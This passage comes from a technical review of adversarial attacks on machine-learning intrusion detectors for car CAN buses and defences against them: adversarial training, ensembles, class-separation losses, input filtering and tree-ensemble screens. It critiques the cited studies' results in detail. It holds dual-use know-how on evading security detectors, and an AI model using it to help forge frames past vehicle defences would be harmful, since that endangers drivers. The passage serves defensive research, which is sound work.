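Adversarial training appeared to improve average clean performance across the five cars. In the table below, the white-box attack success rate is the share of correctly detected malicious inputs that the detector missed after an attack on the detector itself altered them. The grey-box rate is the share of examples that fooled this detector, out of those that had already fooled another detector trained on the same data.

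| Network | Training | Clean F1 | White-box success | Grey-box success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Ordinary | 0.515 | 11.5% | 86.9% |
| | Self-adaptive | 0.657 | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| | Teacher-guided | 0.601 | 23.0% | 51.2% |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 0.813 | 10.6% | 41.2% |
| | Self-adaptive | 0.826 | 4.6% | 26.4% |
| | Teacher-guided | 0.841 | 5.4% | 24.4% |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 0.774 | 8.1% | 23.4% |
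| | Self-adaptive | 0.865 | 4.6% | 17.4% |
| | Teacher-guided | 0.857 | 4.5% | 20.8% |

Viti concludes that adversarial training can improve robustness without harming clean detection, and suggests that it makes the decision boundary smoother. The LSTM's gain in clean F1 comes entirely from the Impala, where ordinary training produced a detector with a false-alarm rate of 7.5%. Without that car, ordinary training has a slightly higher clean F1 (0.868) than self-adaptive (0.861) or teacher-guided training (0.856). The convolutional network's gain comes from the Impala and the Forester, and its F1 fell on the Spark.

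Some of the benefit may also come from extra training. The adversarially trained networks made five passes over each batch, one clean and four altered, compared with one in ordinary training. Every run stopped after at most 30 epochs, so a network that was still learning when ordinary training ended could improve from the extra passes alone.

The white-box results are more encouraging. This time the attacks targeted the defended detectors themselves, and they succeeded about half as often against the convolutional network and the LSTM after adversarial training. They included an adapted version of DeepFool, which the training had not used. The teacher-guided detectors did about as well as the self-adaptive ones, despite Mądry and colleagues' warning.

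Even against the undefended detectors, the attacks succeeded only 8% to 12% of the time, whereas Marchiori and Conti's attacks had left their detectors almost useless. Restricting the attack to valid payloads probably accounts for much of the difference. Longari and colleagues observed that rounding after each step can also stall the search, so the low rates may partly reflect a weak attack. Viti did not test whether the altered payloads would still affect a car.

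For the fully connected network, the white-box rate more than doubled after adversarial training. Viti attributes this largely to the way the measure works. Only malicious frames that a detector catches in the first place can count as successful evasions, so a better detector has more to lose, and the extra frames it catches are likely to be borderline ones. A more useful number is the total missed-attack rate under attack:

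m + (1 − m) · a

where m is the missed-attack rate on clean traffic and a is the attack success rate. If the average white-box rates applied to the Kia Soul, the ordinary network would miss 52% of malicious frames under attack and the self-adaptive one 29%, despite its higher success rate.

Viti also points out that the self-adaptive network's average includes the Impala, where attacks against it had a success rate close to 100%, while the other two networks detected no intrusions there and so had no rate to average. The Impala cannot explain the teacher-guided network's result, because that network's average covers the same four cars as the ordinary network's. Viti reports that the teacher-guided network became more vulnerable to direct attacks on the Forester, although it was better at resisting adversarial examples made using other models.

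Adversarial training also led to attacks that transferred better to other detectors. Examples that fooled the self-adaptive version of the convolutional network fooled other detectors 56% of the time, compared with 30% for examples that fooled the ordinary version. Tests that use only undefended surrogates may therefore underestimate an attacker who uses an adversarially trained one.

### Training on examples that could not exist

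Making realistic adversarial examples is often slow, so unrealistic ones would save time if they protected a model just as well. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on text, botnet traffic (from networks of hijacked computers) and Windows malware. For text, the unrealistic attack introduced misspellings and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack was plain PGD, and the realistic one, FENCE, kept related features such as packet and byte counts consistent with each other.

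The table shows the percentage of realistic adversarial examples that each model classified correctly.

| Data | No defence | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
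| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |

Training the text models on misspellings gave them limited protection, and using four times as many misspellings did not help. Training on PGD examples protected the botnet detectors completely, although none of those examples satisfied the rules of network traffic. For malware, training on unrealistic examples brought little or no benefit.

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the direction and size of the changes to find the reason. On botnet traffic, the two attacks moved inputs in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). For malware, the directions differed and the unrealistic changes were much smaller. Direction cannot be the whole explanation, because the similarity was also high for text, at about 0.9, where the synonym attack reached a wider range of inputs than the misspellings did.

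The perfect botnet scores need some caution because they cover only botnet traffic, so a detector that labels everything malicious would also score 100%. To check clean performance, Dyrmishi and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model scores a random malicious input above a random normal one. This measure does not depend on the threshold, so it does not measure how many false alarms the detector raises. On Rbot it was 63.5% even before any defence, where 50% is chance. Realistic training lowered it more than PGD training did, by eight points compared with one on Virut.

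None of the CAN studies described so far compares training on realistic and unrealistic examples with the same detector. Marchiori and Conti's examples were unrealistic and Viti's were closer to real frames, but the two studies also used different models, labels and data splits. Saving computing time is a weak reason to use unrealistic examples for payload bytes, because rounding a byte takes almost no time. By comparison, FENCE took about eight times as long as PGD to make an example, and the realistic malware attack took more than 20,000 times as long. Checking that a forged payload still affects the car takes the most effort, and neither CAN study attempted it.

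### Results on other tabular data

A CAN frame is a short row of numbers of different kinds, like the tabular data that banks and hospitals use. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested adversarial training on five such datasets with more than 200 models. Their attack combines a gradient search that respects the relations between features and a genetic algorithm that needs no gradient. The table gives accuracy before and after adversarial training for five neural-network designs on two of the datasets, one of phishing web addresses and one of loan applications.

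| Network | Phishing, clean | Phishing, robust | Loans, clean | Loans, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 → 93.9 | 8.9 → 56.7 | 69.5 → 73.9 | 7.9 → 70.3 |
| RLN | 94.4 → 95.2 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 68.3 → 69.5 | 0.0 → 63.0 |
| VIME | 92.5 → 93.4 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 67.0 → 65.5 | 2.4 → 10.4 |
| STG | 93.3 → 94.3 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 66.4 → 15.6 | 53.6 → 12.1 |
| TabNet | 93.4 → 99.5 | 11.0 → 91.8 | 67.4 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.0 |

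Adversarial training made every network much more robust on the phishing data without reducing accuracy on clean inputs. On the loan data, it helped two networks greatly, did little for a third and severely harmed the other two. Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improved robust accuracy in all cases, but in their results STG's robust accuracy on the loan data fell by more than 40 points.

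The clean figures also seem to cover only the class that an attacker wants to disguise, because a network that gave every loan the same label would otherwise score about 20% or 80%, not 0. If so, they don't measure false alarms, and TabNet's rise to 99.5% on phishing might mean only that it had begun to flag nearly everything.

Before adversarial training, the networks' robustness to attacks that ignored the relations between features did not predict their robustness to attacks that respected them. Simonetto and colleagues warn that ignoring these relations overstates robustness and can lead a designer to pick the wrong network. They count an altered row that breaks a relation as a failed attack, so a search that ignores the relations wastes much of its computation.

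They also added artificial rows to the training data, using five generative models and a simple method, Cutmix, which builds a new row by mixing the features of two rows from the same class. Cutmix gave the best robustness in 7 of 20 combinations of network and dataset, more often than any of the generative models, while using no artificial data was best in 4. In the phishing test with the largest budget, TabNet's accuracy stayed above 40% with artificial rows and fell to zero without them. Neither Marchiori and Conti nor Viti tried this on CAN data, where public recordings contain few distinct malicious payloads. A payload mixed from two malicious ones might have no effect on the car, and would then be mislabelled.

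## Combining models and separating classes

Adversarial training changes a detector's training examples and usually leaves its design alone. Researchers have also tried changing the model. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, so an attacker has to fool enough of them at once. Distance-based training changes how a single model represents its inputs, so that a forged message's representation has to shift further before the model classifies the message as normal.

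### Why several models might resist better than one

Suppose five models vote on each frame and the majority decides. If an altered frame fools each model with a probability of 30%, and the models fail independently of one another, the probability that it fools at least three of them is

10 · 0.3³ · 0.7² + 5 · 0.3⁴ · 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

Voting can nearly halve the attacker's success rate, but it can also raise it. A frame that fools each model 60% of the time passes the vote 68% of the time.

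The weak point is the assumption that the models fail independently. Models trained on the same recordings tend to learn the same patterns, which is one reason attacks transfer between them. In Viti's tests on CAN data, 87% of the examples that had fooled another detector also fooled the ordinary fully connected network. If all five models fail on the same frames, so does the vote, and the failure rate stays at 30%.

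An attacker who knows that the detector is an ensemble can also aim at all of its members together, by looking for the change δ that maximises their combined loss:

max_{δ∈S} Σₘ J(θₘ, x + δ, y)

θₘ denotes the parameters of model m. This search needs gradients, which decision trees lack, but attacks such as Boundary and HopSkipJump need only the result of the vote. An ensemble should therefore help most against an attacker who develops attacks on an unrelated surrogate model, and least against one who can query the whole ensemble.

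### Ensembles on computer-network traffic

In image research, "ensemble adversarial training" usually means training one model on adversarial examples generated using several others. Haroon and Ali (2023), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, use the phrase for an ensemble whose members have all been adversarially trained.

Haroon and Ali's ensemble contains a decision tree, a random forest, a logistic regression and a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels a record according to the most similar records in the training data. They left out a support vector machine and naive Bayes because their results under attack were erratic. They generated the adversarial examples using a small neural network outside the ensemble. They trained the classifiers on examples from three methods: PGD, repeated FGSM with momentum, and the Jacobian-based saliency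 map attack (JSMA), which changes the few features that most influence the answer. They kept FGSM for the test.

The table shows the percentage of FGSM-altered records in three public network-traffic datasets that the ensemble and its best single member each classified correctly.

| Dataset | Best member, no defence | Ensemble, no defence | Best member, adversarially trained | Ensemble, adversarially trained |
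|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 77.8 | 65.0 | 97.0 | 98.6 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 57.1 | 52.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| CICIDS17 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 94.4 | 99.9 |

Without adversarial training, the ensemble did worse on all three datasets than its best member, k-nearest neighbours, which the weaker models outvoted. The ensemble still beat the average member, which is useful to a designer who cannot tell in advance which model will perform well. After adversarial training, the ensemble beat its best member, but by only one to two points on two of the datasets. Most of the improvement came from adversarial training, and a designer could have had nearly all of it with one classifier.

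The held-out attack, FGSM, was also not very new. PGD and the momentum method both repeat the FGSM step, so training on them already exposes a detector to something close to FGSM in a stronger form. The examples were all generated using the separate network, so none were designed to attack the finished ensemble.

Oddly, the adversarially trained ensemble was more accurate on altered NSL-KDD records (98.6%) than on unaltered ones (93%). Its accuracy on unaltered records was also 13 points higher than without adversarial training, whereas Debicha and colleagues saw a slight fall on the same dataset. Haroon and Ali describe making altered versions of the test records with each attack method. If the training examples came from those same records, the classifiers were trained on close copies of their test data, and the gains are inflated. The ensemble's 78% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 is also misleading,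 because its F1 was 0.35, which suggests that it did badly on the rarer kinds of traffic.

Haroon and Ali also cite a study that trained several classifiers on three attack methods and tested them on a fourth. The random forest, itself an ensemble of trees, lost only 0.1% on the study's measure, while the classifiers overall lost 4% on one dataset and 18% on the other. In another study they cite, adversarial examples made on a neural network transferred best to other models. This is a problem for ensembles in general, because a neural network is the obvious surrogate for an attacker to train.

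### Two kinds of ensemble on CAN data

The two main results on the CAN bus seem to conflict. Zenden and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on a small neural network also weakened a majority vote among five classifiers. Hossain and Moriano found that extra trees, an ensemble of decision trees, generally resisted such examples better than the other models they tested.

Zenden and colleagues combined the votes of a logistic regression, a decision tree, a support vector machine, k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes. All five models were trained on the same features of the same frames. The transfer was strongest for flooding attacks, where the search succeeded by changing mainly two features. If most of the voters rely on those two features, using five different methods makes little difference. In Haroon and Ali's tests on NSL-KDD, FGSM did the most damage to logistic regression,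 the support vector machine and naive Bayes, which make up a majority of the five voters. Zenden and colleagues report only the result of the vote, so it is unknown whether the same three failed on CAN data.

The trees in Hossain and Moriano's ensembles all use the same method and differ because of randomness in training. A random forest gives each tree a random sample of the data and a random choice of features, then picks the best cut-off at each branch. Extra trees also draws the cut-offs at random. Cut-offs chosen for the best fit tend to cluster, while random ones are more spread out, so a small change to a payload byte may cross the cut-off in some trees but not in others. This would explain the advantage of extra trees, though Hossain and Moriano did not test it.

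The next table shows the percentage of altered malicious frames that each tree-based model missed under PGD at the smaller of their two budgets.

| Attack | Decision tree | Random forest | Extra trees | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames | 13 | 13 | 0 | 50 |
| Forged speed reading | 24 | 30 | 15 | 50 |
| Reverse light off | 81 | 84 | 84 | 88 |
| Reverse light on | 59 | 39 | 15 | 53 |

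Combining trees did not help by itself. XGBoost did worse than the single tree on three of the four attacks, and the random forest did worse on two. Extra trees did much better on three and no better on the fourth. The four models had almost identical MCC scores of 0.907 or 0.908 on unaltered traffic, so the clean results did not predict these differences. At the larger budget, in the reverse-light-on recording, extra trees still had an MCC of 0.49, while the other three models scored between 0.02 and 0.05.

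The two studies do not show that many random trees are a better defence than five different classifiers, because the studies used different cars and input features, and only Zenden and colleagues balanced their data. Both studies also generated their adversarial examples by attacking a surrogate neural network, then tested them on the ensemble. Extra trees may do better because they resemble the surrogate less than the other models do. An attacker could remove that advantage by using a better surrogate or by querying the trees directly.

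Combining detectors that work on different principles might be more effective, since they share fewer weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. Longari and colleagues found that predictors caught some adversarial examples made on autoencoders more easily than the original attacks. However, examples made on predictors were more effective, and the group tested its six detectors one at a time, so the results do not show how a combination would perform against an attacker who targets both kinds at once.

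### Pulling each class together

A neural network turns its input x into a list of numbers, f(x), in its last hidden layer and uses them to choose a label. Each f(x) can be treated as a point in space, and the points for each label form a cloud. Ordinary training only requires the clouds to fall on the correct sides of a boundary. They can be wide and close together, in which case a small change to the input may carry a point across. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes this in terms of the region an attacker can reach from each input. The attack becomes easier when the regions of inputs with different labels overlap.

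Suppose two clouds have centres a distance D apart, every point lies within r of its own centre, and the boundary runs halfway between them. Any point must then move by at least

D/2 − r

to change its label. Distance-based training tries to make r smaller and D larger. With D = 10 and r = 3, a point must move 2 units. If training shrinks the clouds to r = 1, it must move 4.

This arithmetic is incomplete because the attacker changes x, not f(x). A network could multiply every number in its last layer by ten, which would make D ten times larger, but the same change to the input would then move the point ten times as far, so no input would be harder to alter. Separation helps only if the network does not also become more sensitive to its input. Many methods therefore hold the points or the centres at a fixed distance from the origin, but the network can still become more sensitive.

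Triplet loss is a common way to train for separation. It works on three examples at a time: an anchor a, a positive example p with the same label, and a negative example n with a different one. The loss is

max { ‖f(a) − f(p)‖ − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖ + α, 0 }

The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least the margin α. Until then, training pulls the anchor and positive together and pushes the anchor and negative apart. If the anchor is 3 units from the positive and 4 from the negative, with a margin of 2, the loss is 1.

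Li, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training*, combined triplet loss with adversarial training on images. (This is not the Li group that studied brake-related messages.) The anchor is an adversarial example, the positive is the original image it came from, and the negative is an image with another label. For a CAN detector, the corresponding triplet would be an altered forged frame, the same frame before alteration, and a normal frame. The method adds the triplet loss to the usual loss on clean and adversarial examples and makes new adversarial examples each time it retrains the model.

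Robustness depended strongly on the attacks used in training. Models trained on gradient-based attacks such as FGSM had almost no robustness to the Carlini and Wagner attack, a slower method that searches for the smallest change that fools the model. Models trained on the Carlini and Wagner attack withstood FGSM reasonably well. Training on a mixture of both gave the most dependable protection, although it was not the best against either. The triplet loss moved the clouds further apart, but it did not teach the model about attacks missing from its training.

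Li, Yi and colleagues also added their triplet loss to existing defences. Adding it to thermometer encoding cut the error rate under an iterative attack from 20.9% to 13.4%. Athalye and colleagues had already reduced thermometer encoding's accuracy to 30% with a stronger attack in 2018, so a 7.5-point gain under a weaker attack is little evidence of robustness.

 

### Shrinking, pushing back and annealing

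Triplet loss compares individual examples, while other methods work on each class as a whole. Seo, Lee and Kang (2023), in *Cost-free adversarial defense*, trained image classifiers in two steps without adversarial examples. They first placed the points for each class on the surface of a hypersphere (a sphere in many dimensions) with a set radius. They then drew the points as close to its centre as possible, which left each class compact and far from the others. They report a gain of 17.1 percentage points in defence performance, and training up to 30 times faster than an existing distance-based method.

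Lin and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to CAN detectors. Their shrink step pulls examples of the same class together, which reduces r, and their push-back step forces the classes apart, which increases D.

They also use simulated annealing, a search method that looks for the lowest value of a cost without following a gradient. It starts from one candidate solution and tries a random change. It keeps any change that lowers the cost, and keeps one that raises the cost by Δ with probability

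exp(−Δ/T)

The "temperature" T falls as the search goes on. With Δ = 0.1, the search accepts the worse candidate 37% of the time at T = 0.1 but less than 1% of the time at T = 0.02. Early on, it can therefore escape poor solutions that would trap a search that accepted only improvements. If the cost function reflects only known attacks, the search will favour solutions that suit those attacks.

### Results on seen and unseen attacks

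Lin and colleagues tested their method with six attacks and an emulated vehicle. They compared it with undefended detectors and with Li, Yi and colleagues' method, which combines adversarial training with triplet loss. The table gives the average F1 scores.

| Defence | Attacks seen in training | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Adversarial training with triplet loss | 0.64 | 0.47 |
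| Lin and colleagues' method | 0.97 | 0.61 |

Against seen attacks, adversarial training with triplet loss added 0.08, and replacing the triplet loss with the new method added a further 0.33. Against unseen attacks, the first step contributed more, adding 0.23 compared with 0.14 for the second. These averages do not separate the effects of shrinking, pushing back and annealing.

The new method scored 0.36 lower on unseen attacks than on seen ones, but unfamiliarity cannot explain the whole drop. The undefended detectors, which had trained on neither group, scored 0.32 lower on the unseen attacks, so those attacks were probably harder to begin with. A fairer comparison is how much of the gap between the undefended score and a perfect score each defence closed. The new method closed 93% of that gap against seen attacks and 49% against unseen ones.

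A detector with an F1 of 0.61 could miss 56% of malicious traffic and raise no false alarms, or catch every attack but be wrong in 56% of its alarms. On a test set that was half malicious, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67.

The five questions for CAN studies bear on these results as follows:

1. **Attacks on the defended model.** The 0.97 is strong evidence only if the attacks ran against the defended detectors. Examples made on the undefended ones would not test the rearranged clouds.
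2. **Unseen attacks.** Here the study is stronger than most of the CAN work described so far, because it reports them separately.
3. **Clean performance.** A score under attack cannot replace a false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. If 3.2% of frames were malicious, as in Hossain and Moriano's data, a detector with precision and recall both at 0.97 would still flag about one normal frame in a thousand.
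4. **Separate training and test traffic.** Near-copies matter more than usual here, since a test frame that resembles a training frame will land inside the same tight cloud.
5. **Other vehicles.** An emulated vehicle is not a range of real ones, and the clouds reflect the traffic that the detector learned from.

### Why separated classes can mislead an attack

Methods that separate classes can be hard to test, because a network whose classes lie far apart tends to be very confident, and high confidence can make the gradient vanish. For a detector with two outputs, the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the correct label's output is higher by 2, p is 0.88. If training multiplies both outputs by ten, the predicted labels stay the same, but 1 − p falls to about 0.000000002. In 32-bit arithmetic, p then rounds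 to exactly 1 and the computed gradient is zero.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a published image model. PGD was ineffective against the model because nearly all of the gradient had vanished. Dividing the model's outputs by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. They built AutoAttack partly to avoid this problem, and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. A version requiring slightly more computation found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case, and the standard version found it to be more than 10% lower for 13 models.

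AutoAttack's remedy does not apply directly to most CAN detectors. It replaces the usual loss with a ratio that includes the third-largest output, but a detector that chooses between normal and malicious has only two outputs. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, which needs no gradient and would still apply.

Image researchers have grown more cautious about relying on separation alone. Seo and colleagues had offered it as a replacement for adversarial training, but Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) combine the two in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*. They write that earlier methods fell short of the best defences, particularly under white-box attack. They attribute this partly to using adversarial examples to place the class centres, which made the centres unstable. In their method, only clean examples move the centres, while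 both clean and adversarial examples train the rest of the network. They report higher clean accuracy than other adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and competitive robustness.

Separation also cannot help, any more than adversarial training can, when a forged frame matches a genuine one in everything the detector reads.

### Attacks that appear after the car is sold

A detector can train only on attacks that exist when its designers build it, and a car may stay on the road for well over a decade. FGSM dates from 2014, BIM from 2016, the standard form of PGD training from 2017 and AutoAttack from 2020. A detector hardened in 2014 against FGSM, the best method then known, would have faced three stronger attacks within six years. So Lin and colleagues' 0.61 is a better guide over a car's life than their 0.97.

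Even 0.61 may be optimistic, because it averages several attacks and a real attacker can choose the most effective one. Retraining on each new attack method would move that method from the unseen group to the seen one, but only after somebody has discovered it, and only in cars that receive the update.

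## Filtering and screening the detector's input

When a new attack method appears after a car is sold, the manufacturer can retrain the detector or filter its input. A filter can transform every input to remove small alterations, or score each input and reject those that look like adversarial examples. Detectors that keep learning from a car's own traffic also need a check on their new training data, since an attacker may have planted some of it.

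### Transforming every input

A transformation t comes before the detector F, which then classifies t(x) instead of x. The designer hopes that t(x′) will be almost the same as t(x) when x′ is a slightly altered copy of x. Longari and colleagues mention three kinds:

- Smoothing replaces each reading with an average of recent ones. If the readings are 50, 50, 50, 50 and then 54 because of an attacker's nudge, the average is 50.8. Smoothing also shrinks the attack itself, so a forged jump to 90 becomes 58.
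- Quantisation rounds values to a coarser scale. If the scale goes up in steps of 8, every value from 12 to 19 becomes 16. A change from 16 to 18 disappears, but a change from 19 to 20 turns into a jump from 16 to 24.
- Feature selection discards some of the inputs, so that altering them has no effect on the detector.

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo and colleagues (2017) transformed photographs by reducing the number of colour levels, applying JPEG compression, smoothing the image, and rebuilding it from small patches of clean images. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong grey-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box ones. They attributed this to the transformations being random or having no useful gradient, which made them hard to get around.

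Those two properties can also hide a defence's gradient. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues got around the hidden gradients of seven defences, including this one, and reduced the accuracy of its strongest version to 0%. The transformations had made adversarial examples harder to find but had not removed them.

Longari and colleagues suggest that such methods might suit CAN traffic because it is structured and discrete, but they tested none. Quantisation would have to work on signals rather than bytes, because dropping the lowest three bits of a byte does little harm to a temperature but erases three on/off flags. Among the CAN studies discussed so far, Dang and colleagues came closest to a trial by adding noise to their test inputs, but they did not report results without it.

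Longari and colleagues point out that feature selection lets an attacker choose an attack that does not affect the remaining features. For example, Zenden and colleagues' convolutional network reads only identifiers, so payload changes could not fool it, but it also cannot detect a false speed reading that arrives in the right order under the right identifier.

Rajapaksha's doctoral thesis at Robert Gordon University, *Protecting vehicles from cyberattacks* (2024), describes this limit in an identifier-only detector and adds a second detector for payloads. To save computation and remove noise, the payload detector drops payload bytes that are only weakly associated with the others. The thesis does not test whether this feature selection helps against adversarial examples.

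Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, changes the model rather than the input, but it failed for a similar reason. A first network learns the task and gives each training example a probability for every label, and a second network learns to reproduce those probabilities. During training, the designer divides both networks' outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and drops the division once the second network is in use. The second network's outputs are then so large that the gradient almost vanishes. Papernot and colleagues reported that the success rate of attacks on one image classifier fell from 95% to under 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, published a year later, avoided the vanishing gradient and fooled distilled networks as reliably as ordinary ones. Longari and colleagues list an approach of this kind as a possible countermeasure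 but did not try it, and none of the other CAN studies discussed so far used it.

### Spotting unusual paths through a tree ensemble

A screen leaves the input unchanged and checks whether the detector's answer can be trusted. In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) proposed a screen for detectors built from decision trees that requires no change to the detector.

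Each tree in an ensemble applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether a byte is below 40, and assigns it to one of its leaves. The list of leaves an input reaches, one per tree, determines the ensemble's output. There are far more possible lists than training examples. Devos and colleagues counted 385,214 possible lists for an ensemble of only eight small trees on a housing dataset with about 20,600 examples. That dataset has eight features, as many as a CAN payload has bytes.

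Most leaves lean strongly towards one label, so an ordinary input mostly reaches leaves that agree. A small, well-chosen change pushes the input across the cut-offs of several trees at once, and the result is a mixture of leaves that training never produced. The screen measures how unusual the mixture is:

1. Record the list of leaves for every training example that the ensemble classifies correctly.
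2. For a new input x, find its leaves l₁(x), …, l_M(x) and the label the ensemble gives it.
3. Compare this list with every stored list that has the same label, and count the trees in which the leaves differ. The score is the smallest count:

s(x) = min_r Σₘ 1[lₘ(x) ≠ lₘ(r)]

4. Reject x if s(x) is above a threshold.

Here r runs over the stored examples with that label, and M is the number of trees. A frame that reaches the same leaves as one of these examples in 98 of 100 trees scores at most 2.

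Devos and colleagues tested the screen on eight datasets, none from vehicles, and on three kinds of tree ensemble. Each test measured how well it distinguished 500 adversarial examples from up to 2,500 ordinary inputs. It did best overall against four alternatives, and its performance stayed stable as the alterations to the inputs grew.

The simplest alternative was to reject inputs for which the ensemble's predictions were uncertain. This worked well against the smallest alterations, which by construction end up just across the boundary between labels, but it could fail badly against larger ones. On one dataset, the average uncertainty score was 0.68 for the smallest alterations, 0.008 for the largest and 0.017 for ordinary inputs. The ensemble misclassified the most heavily altered inputs with high confidence, so the screen treated them as more reliable than genuine data.

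The average time to score an input was less than a millisecond on every dataset. The time grows with the number of trees and stored examples, but keeping only a small share of the examples barely reduced detection. Devos and colleagues note that choosing the threshold may be difficult in practice.

### The same screen on CAN traffic

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani applied this idea to the CAN bus in *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025), with a focus on speed. A classical CAN bus at full speed can carry about 8,900 frames a second, or one every 112 microseconds. Searching all the stored lists took far longer than that, and faster approximate searches raised too many false alarms.

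An autoencoder replaced the search. It learns to rebuild the lists of leaves from correctly classified training frames, and a new frame is suspect if the autoencoder rebuilds its list poorly. Leaf numbers are only names, so leaf 3 is no closer to leaf 4 than to leaf 200. The training loss therefore caps the error for each tree at 1, so that the loss behaves like a count of differing leaves.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani describe the two methods as mathematically equivalent, but their proof shows only that the capped error ranks frames in the same way as the count of differing leaves when both compare a frame with its nearest stored list. It also assumes that adversarial examples lie further from the stored lists than ordinary frames do, and the list an autoencoder rebuilds may not be one of the stored lists. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the autoencoder works as well as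 the search.

The experiments used traffic from a 2019 Ford with classical CAN and a 2021 Genesis G80 with CAN FD. The defence protected a random forest on the Ford data and an XGBoost detector on the Genesis data, each with 254 trees. Three fifths of the data was used to train the detector, another fifth to train a surrogate for making the adversarial examples, and the rest for testing. Most attacks could change only the payload. The table gives averages over five rounds.

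| Car | Screen | Adversarial examples caught | Ordinary frames rejected | Time per frame (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Full search | 100% | 0% | 6,299 |
| Ford | Autoencoder | 100% | 0% | 74 |
| Genesis | Full search | 100% | under 0.1% | 31,539 |
| Genesis | Autoencoder | 99.9% | 0.1% | 56 |

On a laptop processor, the autoencoder was about 85 times faster on the Ford data and more than 500 times faster on the Genesis data, with almost no loss of accuracy. Training it took between 21 and 199 minutes without a graphics processor, and the designer has to repeat this whenever the detector is retrained. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani acknowledge that the single large autoencoder uses a fair amount of memory. They do not report trying a full search through fewer stored lists, a less demanding remedy that Devos and colleagues' results suggest.

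A second set of small autoencoders, one for each type of attack, classified rejected frames by the type of attack they had been before they were altered. It was right 93% of the time on the Ford data and every time on the Genesis data. These classifications could help an analyst work out an attacker's goal.

The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence of performance under harder conditions. Both detectors had already classified the unaltered test traffic without error to three decimal places, which suggests that the data were easy to classify. The main test used equal numbers of ordinary frames and adversarial examples, although Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani report that the results held when adversarial examples made up 10% of traffic or less. They do not report how many altered frames would have fooled the detector without the screen. If the surrogate was a poor match for the detector, some of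 the frames the screen rejected may have posed no threat.

### Testing traffic in batches

Aliyu, Van Engelenburg and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Detection of Adversarial Examples*, screened whole batches of traffic. Each car trains a random forest on its own data and shares only the model. The combined trees form the detector, a federated forest. A blockchain records a fingerprint of each shared model so that later tampering can be detected. The detector's inputs are nine summary statistics, such as the mean and spread, of identifier timing over a window of 1,000 values.

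The screen asks whether a batch of new inputs could come from the same distribution as known traffic. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = max_f [ (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ f(yⱼ) ]

The xᵢ are n known inputs and the yⱼ are m new ones. The maximum is the largest difference between the two groups' averages of f, over a fixed family of smooth functions. A statistical test then gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups came from the same source. If that probability is below 5%, the screen reports adversarial examples in the batch.

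The test data came from a Kia Soul and covered normal driving and three types of attack. Aliyu and colleagues made adversarial examples on other models, using FGSM, JSMA and one method each for support vector machines and decision trees. They altered the summary statistics directly. The detector was about 97% accurate before the adversarial attacks.

| Method | Detector's accuracy under attack | Did the batch test notice? |
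|---|---|---|
| FGSM, large budget | about 18% | Yes, with 50 to 100 inputs in most cases |
| Support vector machine method | about 20% | Yes, with 50 to 100 inputs |
| FGSM, moderate budget | below 34% | No |
| Decision tree method | about 34% | Only in flooding attacks |
| JSMA | almost unchanged | Rarely |

The screen missed JSMA, but that attack barely affected the detector. The decision tree attack and FGSM at the moderate budget are more worrying, since both did severe damage and mostly got past the screen. Aliyu and colleagues conclude that the screen is effective, but their results support this only for the most conspicuous alterations.

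The test can also show only that a batch of 100 inputs contains adversarial examples, not identify which ones they are. Mixing in normal traffic weakened it, in one case once the normal share passed about 10%, and forged frames are usually a small minority on a real bus. The test assumes independent inputs, but consecutive inputs in a car would be near-copies of each other. Aliyu and colleagues mention about 80,000 training inputs from a little over four million messages, so their 1,000-value windows must overlap heavily.

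To catch single inputs, they retrained the detector with an extra label, "adversarial", for the examples that the screen could find. When trained on examples from FGSM and the support vector machine method, the detector was 97.6% accurate on those types. Training on examples from all four methods reduced accuracy to 63%. The JSMA examples in particular resemble ordinary traffic, so the detector had to learn to give nearly identical inputs different labels.

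### When the attacker knows about the screen

An attacker who faces only a detector F needs an altered frame x′ that F labels normal. With a screen in place, the frame must also score below the screen's threshold:

F(x′) = normal and s(x′) ≤ τ

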